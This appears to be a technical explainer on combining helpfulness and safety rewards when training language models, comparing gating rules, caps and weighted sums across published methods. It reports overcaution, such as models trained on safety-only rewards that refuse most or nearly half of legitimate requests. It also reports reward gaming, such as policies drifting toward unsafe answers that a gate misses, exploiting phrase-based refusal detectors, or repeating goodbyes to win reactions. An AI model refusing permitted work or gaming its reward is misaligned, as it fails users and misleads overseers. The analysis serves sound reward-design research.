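This rule is risky for safety. If average safety is at 95% of its maximum, average helpfulness is at 50% and γ is 1, safety's weight is a tenth of helpfulness's. The 5% shortfall in safety may come from the most dangerous answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a reward near its maximum will stay there.

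### When the safety score barely varies

When every answer to a prompt is safe, normalizing safety scores within the group can magnify trivial differences. Suppose four answers have safety scores of 0.981, 0.980, 0.982 and 0.981. Their advantages are 0, −1.41, 1.41 and 0, the same as for scores of 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5. In a group of 16, if 15 answers have the same score and one differs, that one gets an advantage of 3.87 or −3.87, however small the difference.

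*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains this by treating a score as true quality plus noise. If the noise has a variance of 0.01 and true quality has a variance of 1, noise makes up about 1% of the variance GRPO normalizes. If the answers are almost equally good and the true variance is 0.001, noise makes up 91%. In the same paper, training without dividing by the standard deviation raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on a chat test from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound, under which halving a prompt's reward variance doubles the minimum noise in its gradient if other factors stay the same.

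*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that purely random scores have an expected gradient of zero, so they would slow training without pushing the model in any particular direction. But reward models make consistent errors. If a safety model slightly prefers answers that open with an apology, normalization can turn that preference into strong pressure to apologize, even on harmless prompts.

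Adding the scores before normalizing can also magnify tiny differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewards that pull in opposite directions can leave their sum almost constant. Suppose four answers have helpfulness scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and safety scores of −2, −1.1, 1 and 2.1. The sums are 0, −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which GRPO normalizes to 0, −1.41, 0 and 1.41. Normalizing each score before adding leaves all four results within 0.05 of zero. Separate normalization is therefore safer when helpfulness and safety conflict, but riskier when safety barely varies.

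Giving the safety reward a smaller weight may not help either. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that when a minor reward supplies nearly all the variation in a group's total reward, GRPO cancels that reward's weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation. GDPO applies weights after normalizing each reward, so a smaller safety weight reduces the noise, but it also weakens the safety signal on prompts where the responses really do differ in safety.

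When a safety score barely varies, normalizing it can amplify noise. Normalized scores don't show this in training logs, because their standard deviation stays at 1, so it helps to log the raw mean and raw within-group standard deviation of each reward. One warning sign is a safety score with a high, flat mean and a shrinking raw spread, while safety advantages stay as large as before. Another is large safety advantages on prompts where people judge every answer safe. *LightningRL* (2026) tracks a "Collapse Ratio", the share of answer pairs with almost equal advantages. This ratio detects when advantages no longer separate the answers, but it can look healthy when the differences are only amplified noise.

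Many implementations add a constant, often 0.000001, to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. In the example of four safe answers, the standard deviation is about 0.0007, hundreds of times larger, so the constant has no practical effect. A useful minimum for the standard deviation has to be based on the reward model's noise, which the developer can estimate by scoring rewordings of an answer that keep its meaning. With a minimum of 0.05, the advantages of ±1.41 would shrink to ±0.02, while the advantages in a group with both safe and unsafe answers would stay the same.

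## Letting the safety score act as a gate

If the safety score acts as a gate, no amount of helpfulness can make up for failing the safety test, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much helpfulness would justify a given loss of safety.

*LaMDA* (2022) describes an early gate at Google, in a dialogue model that wrote several candidate replies and then rated them itself. Google had fine-tuned it to predict crowdworkers' ratings. The system dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

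quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Their quality scores are 3.3 and 3.5, so the second reply wins. But if the second reply's predicted safety is below the threshold, the first wins, no matter how high the second's quality score is.

The ratings took little extra computation, because the network had already processed the reply and needed only a few more tokens to rate it. Google also rated 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept 800,000 that were safe and of good quality, and fine-tuned the model on them.

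This filter doesn't need safety and quality scores to share a scale, because it compares safety only with a threshold and quality only with the quality of other replies. Reinforcement learning is harder, because even an answer that fails the safety test needs a reward, and that reward has to be sensible relative to the rewards of answers that passed.

### Llama 2's rule

Meta gave failed answers their safety score. The full rule for Llama 2 is

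- score = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15
- score = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta then took the logit of this score and whitened it.

Touvron and colleagues published two answers, one explaining Ponzi schemes and one refusing to help a dealer cheat car buyers. These answers show how much the selected score depends on the tag. The table gives the score the rule would select for each, with its logit in brackets.

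| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Selected score with tag | Selected score without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 (−1.32) | 0.98 (3.89) |
| Refuses to help cheat car buyers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 (2.94) | 0.20 (−1.39) |

Training would discourage the Ponzi answer and encourage the refusal if the prompt has the tag, and do the reverse if it doesn't. Without the tag, the Ponzi answer passes the gate because its safety score of 0.21 is above the 0.15 threshold, and it receives nearly the highest possible helpfulness score.

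Both answers come from Meta's safety work, so prompts like these would probably have had tags in training. But the same arithmetic applies to any dangerous answer to an untagged prompt if its scores are similar.

### What a threshold of 0.15 misses

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsafe. For every 1,000 unsafe answers, the gate would catch 550, miss 450, and also flag about 68 safe answers.

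The missed 45% matters little on tagged prompts, because the safety score applies there anyway. A missed answer with a safety score of 0.3 still gets only 0.3. On untagged prompts, every missed answer gets its helpfulness score instead. Meta's helpfulness model offers only a little protection there. For example, it scored the Ponzi answer 0.98.

The miss rate on untagged prompts could be higher or lower than 45%, because the prompts in Meta's safety data were adversarial and most of them would have been tagged. The gate is mainly meant to catch unsafe answers to prompts that nobody thought dangerous, and Meta published no recall figure for those.

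Training can also raise the miss rate, because an unsafe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.98 is among the highest-scoring answers if the gate misses it. The policy will therefore produce more of the kinds of unsafe answers that the gate misses, unless the developer keeps retraining the safety model on new ones, as Meta did.

A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers. At 0.5, Meta's safety model had a recall of 90.4%. But a higher threshold would also flag more harmless answers, such as one that described the dessert "sex in a pan" as an Asian stir-fry, which scored 0.47.

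False alarms are a bigger problem on ordinary prompts than the gate's precision of 0.89 suggests, because fewer of the answers are unsafe. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the gate flagged about 5% of the safe answers. If only 100 of every 10,000 answers to untagged prompts were unsafe, the gate would catch 55 of them and wrongly flag about 530 safe answers, so its precision would be about 9%.

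That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since safe answers to ordinary questions should get higher safety scores than safe answers to provocative ones. Still, each false alarm replaces a good helpfulness score with a safety score below 0.15, which teaches the assistant to avoid a harmless answer. A low threshold is reasonable for a gate that covers mostly ordinary prompts, as long as the tags catch most of the dangerous ones.

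### What the rule ignores

On tagged prompts, the helpfulness score has no effect, so a bare refusal with a safety score of 0.95 ranks above a careful, informative answer with 0.94. The safety model's training mixture includes helpfulness data, which offsets this a little.

On untagged prompts, the safety score doesn't affect the reward once it is above the threshold. Two equally helpful answers with safety scores of 0.16 and 0.99 get the same reward, so the rule doesn't train the assistant to choose the safer one.

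The reward also jumps at the threshold. The table shows four invented answers to an untagged prompt.

| Safety | Helpfulness | Selected score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −1.82 |
| 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 |

In the first two rows, a 0.02 difference in safety score changes the logit by 5.7. The safety model can't measure safety that precisely, so near the threshold its random errors determine whether training strongly encourages or discourages an answer.

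In the last two rows, the slightly safer answer gets the lower reward. This can happen whenever an answer passes the gate with a helpfulness score below 0.15. Short refusals are the most likely to be affected, because they are safe but rate poorly for helpfulness. The refusal to help cheat car buyers has a helpfulness score of 0.20, just above that threshold. If its prompt had no tag, its reward would be only 0.43 higher on the logit scale than that of an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14.

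A developer can prevent the reversal by subtracting a constant from the logits of all answers that fail the gate. If the constant is large enough, every failed answer ranks below every answer that passed, and the failed answers keep their order among themselves. But this makes the jump at the threshold even larger, which makes the safety model's errors there more harmful.

### Choosing between two versions of an answer

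Meta also used the safety model as a filter in a later stage of training, called context distillation. The procedure was:

1. Take an adversarial prompt and put a safety instruction in front of it, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant".
2. Let the assistant answer. The instruction usually makes the answer safer.
3. Remove the instruction and fine-tune the assistant to give the same answer to the bare prompt.

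Meta also tried instructions tailored to the type of risk. For misinformation, for example, the instruction included a template for refuting the false claim first and then providing evidence. These tailored instructions raised safety scores more than the general ones.

The method made answers vaguer and more focused on generic concerns when the assistant already handled a prompt well, because the assistant gave the instruction too much weight. Meta therefore scored the original and new answers with the safety model and kept the new one only if it scored higher. According to Touvron and colleagues, this preserved most of the benefit on prompts the assistant handled badly and limited the damage on the others.

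This filter is more robust than the 0.15 threshold in one respect, because it depends only on how the safety model orders two answers to the same prompt. The scores don't need a meaningful border between safe and unsafe. Meta's safety model ordered pairs well when only one answer was safe.

When both versions are safe, the filter is much less reliable, because the safety model ordered such pairs only slightly better than chance. The filter also ignores helpfulness, so a vague answer replaces a specific one if the safety model rates it slightly higher, which is the fault Meta wanted to avoid. A simple additional check would be to limit how far the helpfulness score can fall.

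### Qwen3Guard's two rewards

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) provides the clearest test of what happens when a gate ignores helpfulness. Qwen3Guard is a family of models that classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its developers at Alibaba used the 4-billion-parameter version to train an assistant of the same size, Qwen3-4B, with two different rewards.

The guard-only reward is 1 if the classifier judges both the assistant's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" counts as not safe. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score, h, from a separate reward model called WorldPM:

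- reward = min(−10, h), if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- reward = min(−5, h), if the answer is a refusal
- reward = h, otherwise

The function min takes the smaller of two numbers, so an unsafe answer gets at most −10 and a refusal gets at most −5. Suppose the assistant writes four answers to a harmful request. One complies, with a helpfulness score of 4, one refuses, with a score of 1, and two offer safe alternatives, with scores of 2 and 3. Their rewards are −10, −5, 2 and 3.

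The Qwen developers trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which, like the related method GRPO, normalizes rewards within each group. The four advantages would be −1.41, −0.47, 0.85 and 1.03. The assistant learns mainly to offer a safe alternative, and secondarily to offer the better one. If a group contained only refusals and unsafe answers, the refusals would still receive higher advantages.

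All the training prompts were harmful. The developers sampled eight answers to each candidate prompt and kept only the prompts that produced both safe and unsafe answers. They did this because the assistant learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. This left 13,700 examples for training with written reasoning and 6,700 for training without it.

They tested the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. They used a much larger Qwen model and a separate classifier, WildGuard, to judge safety, so that training and testing didn't share the same judge. The last column shows how often the assistant's answers beat those of a reference model on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests.

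| Mode and reward | Safe, Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refused | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| No reasoning, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| No reasoning, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
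| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only reward produced an assistant that refused almost everything. Refusing was the easiest way to earn the full point, and because training included no harmless prompts, nothing discouraged it. The hybrid reward kept most of the safety gain and brought refusals slightly below their original level.

The Qwen Team emphasizes the WildGuard figures, which give the hybrid assistants safety scores above 97%. The larger Qwen model was stricter, judging 13.5% of one hybrid assistant's answers and 16.6% of the other's to be unsafe. By its standard, avoiding blanket refusals made the assistants less safe. One possible reason is that the hybrid gate was looser than the guard-only one. The hybrid formula penalizes "unsafe" answers, but its treatment of "controversial" ones is unspecified, and the gate would be looser if those counted as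 acceptable.

The report also does not specify whether the refusal figures cover all the test prompts or only the 210 harmless ones. If they cover all the prompts, the hybrid assistants learned to respond safely to harmful requests without refusing. Otherwise, the figures measure false refusals and don't show how the assistants handled harmful requests.

The effect on other abilities was mixed. With reasoning, the hybrid assistant's score fell from 55.9% to 51.2% on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, and from 65.6% to 63.5% on AIME, a mathematics contest. Without reasoning, both scores fell by about 1 point, and programming improved slightly.

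The hybrid rule fixes one weakness of Llama 2's gate by counting a passing answer's quality even on harmful prompts, but it can give the same score to failed answers that differ. An unsafe answer gets exactly −10 unless WorldPM's score is lower, whether it contains a rude remark or instructions for a weapon. Refusals usually get −5, whether or not they explain the danger. Llama 2's rule preserves such differences because it gives failed answers their own safety scores.

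The caps also don't guarantee that a safe, useful answer will outscore a refusal. An answer with a helpfulness score of −7 would rank below a refusal at −5. A developer who reuses these numbers with a different reward model should first check the range of that model's scores.

*SaFeR-VLM* (2025) uses both a gate and caps for models that handle images as well as text. Only answers that pass a safety gate get quality scores, which run from 1 to 10 and cover areas such as logic, accuracy and use of the image. If a passing answer contains invented details, its scores for reasoning and for the final answer can't exceed 4. A cap suits faults that are serious but shouldn't cancel out an answer's other merits.

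### A gate that tests for refusals

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, turn the gate around. On harmless prompts, the helpfulness score counts only if the answer is not a refusal. The training data need only a label on each prompt, harmful or harmless, and the reward has these parts:

- On a harmful prompt, the assistant earns points for correct formatting and for refusing.
- On a harmless prompt, it earns points for formatting and loses points for refusing.
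- If it answers a harmless prompt, it also earns its normalized helpfulness score, provided that score is above the average for the group.

Below-average answers get 0 for helpfulness instead of a negative score. Zhang and colleagues did not want to penalize mediocre but legitimate answers, since doing so could have interfered with the safety signal.

A program detects refusals by looking for set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". This takes little compute and leaves no learned safety model for the assistant to exploit. But on harmful prompts it equates refusing with being safe. A response that offers a good alternative but lacks these phrases gets no safety credit, while one that includes a phrase and then complies might get full credit.

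A later comparison by a rival team suggests that this reward improves a model's answers more than its understanding of risk. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaAlign to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The share of safe answers on the StrongREJECT test rose from 52.1% to 86.6%, but the model's score on a test of whether its reasoning correctly identifies the risks in a request fell from 24.6% to 13.0%.

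### SAVeR² and credit for usefulness

Sun and colleagues put a gate into the instructions for the model that grades answers, GPT-4o. For a harmful prompt, the grader scores the final answer as follows:

| Final answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Fails to avoid the identified risk, or breaks general safety rules | 0 |
| Meets both safety conditions | 0.5 |
| Meets both safety conditions and is useful | 1.0 |

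Usefulness here means explaining why the assistant can't help and, where possible, suggesting a safe alternative. An unsafe answer gets no credit for usefulness. A bare refusal gets half the points, so the reward favors more useful refusals, unlike Qwen's guard-only reward.

The grader uses a separate scale for harmless prompts that look dangerous. It awards 0.2 points for each of five qualities, such as recognizing the user's legitimate aim and offering a practical solution. If the answer contains harmful content, the total drops to 0.

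To help the grader, a second language model wrote guidelines for each prompt in advance, such as a list of harmful details an answer might contain. With these guidelines, GPT-4o's average error compared with human scores fell from 0.16 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The safety column averages results on two tests, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the last column averages results on three sets of harmless prompts. STAR-1 is a rival method that fine-tunes the assistant on example answers.

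| Training | Safe answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts that look dangerous | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR², with such prompts | 96.0% | 22.3% |

Rewarding useful refusals did not prevent false ones. When trained without the harmless prompts, the assistant refused nearly half of the legitimate requests, because a reward for responding well to harmful requests doesn't teach it which requests are harmful. Adding the harmless prompts more than halved the false refusals and lowered safety by 3 points, but the assistant still refused legitimate requests almost five times as often as before training.

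The gate's contribution is hard to isolate. When Sun and colleagues removed this part of the reward, the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 98.4% to 66.4%, the largest drop for any component they tested. But this change removed the points for safety as well as the gate, and they did not test a version that awards the half point for usefulness whether or not the answer is safe.

### When other rewards bypass the gate

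SAVeR²'s gate applies to only one part of the total reward. Sun and colleagues add other rewards of up to 1 point each, including one for reasoning that identifies the risks without containing harmful details and one for consistency between the reasoning and the answer. They also list usefulness as a separate reward. An unsafe answer therefore gets 0 from the gated part but keeps any points from the other rewards.

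Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes in its reasoning that a harmful request is fine. The reasoning itself contains no harmful details, so it earns half a point. The table compares two ways the assistant could continue and excludes the separate usefulness reward.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Gated safety score | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the harmful request | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
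| Refuses without explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The harmful answer can score higher than the refusal because it follows from the reasoning, while the refusal contradicts it. Correct reasoning followed by a useful refusal would earn 3 points, so training still favors the right behavior overall. But until the assistant learns to recognize a given kind of risk, it can earn a higher total by acting on its mistaken reasoning.

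*AUDITPLAN* (2026) has a similar reversal. There the assistant first writes a plan that identifies the threat in a request, then answers. The base reward depends on both:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Badly formatted | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for a safe answer with a wrong plan is meant to stop the assistant from refusing everything without understanding why. But it also makes the reward after a wrong plan half a point higher for an unsafe answer than for a safe one. An assistant that often gets its plans wrong could gain by formatting them badly, since that raises the reward for a safe answer from −0.5 to 0. Other terms in the full reward could offset these differences.

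Both designs could remove the reversal and keep their incentive for sound reasoning by applying the gate last. In SAVeR², harmful content would set the whole total to 0, so the refusal in the example would score higher, at 1.0 to 0. In *AUDITPLAN*, an unsafe answer after a wrong plan would need a reward below −0.5. The grader's accuracy would then matter even more, because one mistaken judgment of harm would remove all the credit a good answer earned.

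## Adding the scores with weights

A gate needs a threshold, and the reward jumps there. A weighted sum avoids both problems. The developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

reward = w_h × helpfulness + w_s × safety

Only the ratio of the weights affects which answer ranks highest, so a developer can fix w_h at 1 and adjust only the safety weight, w. The reward changes smoothly with both scores, but a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other.

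### The break-even point

Suppose the assistant writes three answers to a harmful request. The table gives invented scores and the reward under three safety weights.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward, w = 0.3 | Reward, w = 1 | Reward, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 4 | −3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | −11.0 |
| Offers a safe alternative | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Refuses without explanation | −1 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

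Two answers tie when w equals the difference in helpfulness divided by the difference in safety. The harmful answer is 3 points more helpful than the safe alternative and 5 points less safe, so they tie at w = 0.6. The refusal is 2 points less helpful than the alternative and 0.5 points safer, so they tie at w = 4. The alternative ranks first at any w between 0.6 and 4.

These limits depend on the scores. At w = 1, the harmful answer would overtake the alternative if its helpfulness score rose above 6, and at w = 3, if it rose above 16. A higher weight raises the helpfulness score a harmful answer needs to win, but a high enough score can still win, and training keeps pushing helpfulness scores up.

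But if helpfulness scores are capped at 5, the harmful answer in the table can never beat the alternative once w exceeds 0.8. Ruling out smaller safety lapses takes a larger weight. An answer with a safety score of 1.5 and a helpfulness score of 5 still beats the alternative unless w exceeds 8, and at that weight the bare refusal also ranks above the alternative.

The other way to keep helpfulness from offsetting serious harm is to cap the helpfulness score and let the safety score fall without limit. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues do this by adding log-sigmoids of centered scores in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats a reference answer, so it can't rise above 0 but can fall indefinitely.

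In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both standards. Another has a 45% chance on one standard, taken here to be safety, and a 99% chance on the other. The raw centered scores add up to 4.39 in both cases, so an ordinary sum rates the answers equally. The log-sigmoids add up to −0.21 for the balanced answer and −0.81 for the lopsided one. Under the log-sigmoid rule, an answer with less than an 81% chance on safety always scores below the balanced one, however helpful it is. When Wang and colleagues trained assistants both ways, those trained with the ordinary sum usually fell short on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

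A developer can also require a response to pass a safety test before its weighted scores count. *SaFeR-VLM* does this with a weighted average of quality scores, one of which is for safety awareness. Good reasoning can then make up for a low safety awareness score, but not for a failed safety test.

### Sparrow and Gemini

DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could search the web, is an early example of adding separate scores. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules for the agent, such as not offering financial advice and not pretending to have a body. In one task, human raters picked the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make the agent break a particular rule and recorded whether it did.

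The researchers trained a preference model on the choices and a rule model on the records of violations. The rule model reads a conversation and one rule, and estimates the probability that the agent broke it. During reinforcement learning, the reward was

reward = whitened preference score + average of the whitened rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

Averaging over 23 rules makes the penalty for breaking any one rule small. Suppose the rule model is always certain and always right. If 1% of replies break a rule, breaking it lowers a reply's score by about 0.44 points, which a preference score 0.44 standard deviations higher would offset. If 30% of replies break the rule, the penalty is only 0.09 points.

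In use, Sparrow could also generate eight candidate replies, half of them based on search results, and show the user the one with the highest value of

σ(preference score − average preference score) × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

where p_i is the probability that the reply follows rule i and n is the number of rules. This formula multiplies instead of adding, but the root weakens each rule much as the average does. With 23 rules, if a reply has a p of 0.01 for one rule and 1 for all the others, the second factor is still 0.82.

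Despite these small penalties for violations, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in only 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so. Training on the preference score alone had made replies more popular but had also increased violations. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and so did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts. Combining the two worked best, so the low violation rate was not due to the summed score alone.

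Sparrow did not improve on five rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as a lack of data and persuasive but unsuitable search results. Another is that many of the people who chose between replies had never done the rule task and may have preferred replies that broke a rule. The preference model would then reward what the rule model penalizes, and the two scores can cancel when added.

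Google's first report on its Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), also describes a weighted sum of helpfulness, factuality and safety scores, which Google used to train a reward model with several heads. Google published neither the weights nor a comparison with another rule, so the report doesn't show how well the sum worked. A later version of the report instead says that Google added safety-specific preference data to the training mixture for its general reward model.

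### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

Sparrow's developers gave every rule the same weight. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fit the weights to examples instead. Their method keeps an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and adds a safety score made of many small judgments. The ideal answer depends on the type of prompt:

| Prompt type | Example | Ideal answer |
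|---|---|---|
| Comply | How to steal a base in baseball | Full, useful answer |
| Hard refusal | How to make a bomb | Short apology and a statement that the assistant can't help |
| Soft refusal | A user who wants to harm themselves | Sympathy and encouragement to seek help, without giving methods |

The method works as follows:

1. Write yes-or-no statements about answers, called propositions. OpenAI used 21, for example that the answer contains a short apology, criticizes the user or includes disallowed content.
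2. Have a language model estimate the probability that each proposition is true of a given answer. The researchers refined this grader's instructions using 518 answers that they had labeled by hand.
3. Use these probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to fall into each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The propositions and classes together give 18 to 23 numbers per answer, depending on the prompt type.
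4. Generate four answers of known quality for each training prompt. For a hard-refusal prompt, these are an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer that complies.
5. Fit the weights so that better answers get higher total rewards.
6. Train the assistant with PPO on the total reward.

The total reward is

total = helpfulness score + w_1 φ_1 + w_2 φ_2 + … + w_N φ_N

where each φ is one of the numbers from the third step. To fit the weights, the researchers minimized this loss over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

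loss = max(0, 1 + total of the worse answer − total of the better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb instructions a score of 3 and an ideal refusal a score of 1. The rule part then has to favor the refusal by at least 3 points to bring the loss to zero. The fit uses the helpfulness model's actual scores, so the developer doesn't have to guess how many points are needed to offset them. The fit runs in a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

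With the largest grader, the fitted reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons on hard-refusal prompts and 1.5% on comply prompts. With the smallest grader, the error rate on comply prompts was 32.7%. The fit is also reliable only for answers similar to the examples. If the rule part gives refusals exactly 3 more points and the assistant learns to write bomb instructions that score 5 for helpfulness, the instructions again get a higher total score than a refusal.

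OpenAI compared the method with two baselines. The helpful-only baseline had no safety data. For the human-feedback baseline, annotators ranked answers to the safety prompts, and the researchers added these rankings to the reward model's training data. People familiar with the safety policy then judged the assistants' answers:

| Training | Not unsafe | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
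| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. Rule Based Rewards had the best balance, but the human-feedback assistant was safer.

The first version of the human-feedback baseline refused every harmless prompt in the test, because only a third of the harmless training prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. Although safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, the missing examples made refusals score almost as high as helpful answers. The table shows results for a corrected version.

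### Why the helpful-only baseline does so well

An assistant with no safety training came within 1.3 points of the best F1, probably mainly because 283 of the 353 test prompts were harmless and only 70 called for a refusal. The published margins of error suggest that the "not unsafe" column covers all 353 prompts, and almost any assistant gives safe answers to harmless questions.

The helpful-only assistant gave unsafe answers 6.4% of the time, which would be about 22 answers. If they were all responses to the 70 harmful prompts, it failed on almost a third of those prompts. That agrees with a separate test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The next table combines the WildChat results with results from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and applies the same F1 formula to both.

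| Training | Safe answers, WildChat | Not refused, XSTest | F1 from these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 69.3% | 99.5% | 81.7 |
| Human feedback | 99.8% | 95.5% | 97.6 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 96.0% | 99.5% | 97.7 |

The helpful-only assistant now scores far below the other two, which are practically tied. The advantage of Rule Based Rewards over human feedback therefore depends on which harmless prompts the test includes. The advantage of Rule Based Rewards over helpful-only training is much larger than the F1 of 97.1 against 95.8 suggests.

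Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone also reduced unsafe answers, and they suspect this happened because the data encouraged politeness. The helpful-only assistant refused to explain how to make a bomb, but it lectured the user, which the researchers counted as bad style.

### Fitted weights and hand-set weights

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave the ideal class a weight of 1, acceptable answers with flaws in style 1/3, unacceptable or illogical answers −1/3 and disallowed content −1. In a further run, they multiplied all these weights by 10. The results are for a smaller assistant than the one above, and OpenAI's automatic grader judged the answers:

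| Safety weights | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused | Hard refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only) | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

(The original table appears to have the headings of the safety and refusal columns the wrong way round. The version here follows the researchers' description of the results.)

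Multiplying the weights by 10 raised safety by 2.4 points and refusals of harmless requests by 2.6 points. The fitted weights gave the fewest such refusals of the three settings but also the least safe answers. The standard errors of the safety and refusal figures range from 0.5 to 1.7 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference is in style. The small hand-set weights discouraged most unsafe answers but were too weak to outweigh the higher scores that the helpfulness model gave to some kinds of refusal.

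The rule part can also correct a reward model that is too cautious. Adding it to the human-feedback reward model raised the share of harmless requests that the smaller assistant answered from 75.3% to 91.7%, but lowered safety from 99.3% to 96.2%.

### Adding users' reactions to the mix

Adding a third reward can upset the balance between helpfulness and safety. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. They used it alongside separate helpfulness and safety reward models to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and set the weight on reactions to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

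Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much each task counted in training. No answer received two scores, and there was no break-even point for a single answer. The objectives still competed, because all three tasks changed the same assistant:

| Weight on reactions | Helpfulness score | Harmful answers | False refusals | Change in heart reactions | Answers containing "bye" |
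|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | +28% | 2.8% |

Meta measured the heart reactions in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. The 9.7% increase has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. At the highest weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

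Helpfulness fell steadily as the weight on reactions rose. The rate of harmful answers rose by about 1.4 percentage points at the lower weight and no further at the higher one, though Han and colleagues give no margin of error. One likely cause is that users rarely give a refusal a heart, so the reaction model gave low scores even to justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to offset the bias.

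That reward also counted for less as the total weight grew. A safety weight of 0.3 is 30% of the total when the weights add up to 1.0, but only 23% when they add up to 1.3. A developer who adds a new reward has to raise the safety weight to keep its share the same. For the goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with a rule that counts the reaction score only if the helpfulness score is high.

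### Choosing the weights

A weight means little until the scores share a scale, so normalization comes first. The developer can then narrow the range before any training:

1. Collect prompts with several answers each and decide which answer should win. Include harmful requests as well as harmless ones that look dangerous.
2. Score the answers and calculate the break-even weight for each pair.
3. Find the lower limit, which is the highest break-even weight among pairs where a harmful answer must lose to a safer one.
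4. Find the upper limit, which is the lowest break-even weight among pairs where a useful answer must beat a safer but less useful one, such as a refusal.
5. Train with a few weights between the limits and compare the results.

Sometimes the lower limit is above the upper one. If one harmful request needs a weight above 3 and one medical question needs a weight below 2, no single weight ranks the responses to both correctly. The developer then has to improve the reward models, use different weights for different types of prompt, as OpenAI did, or choose another rule. A few mislabeled or badly scored pairs can also produce this result, so it helps to read the pairs that set the limits.

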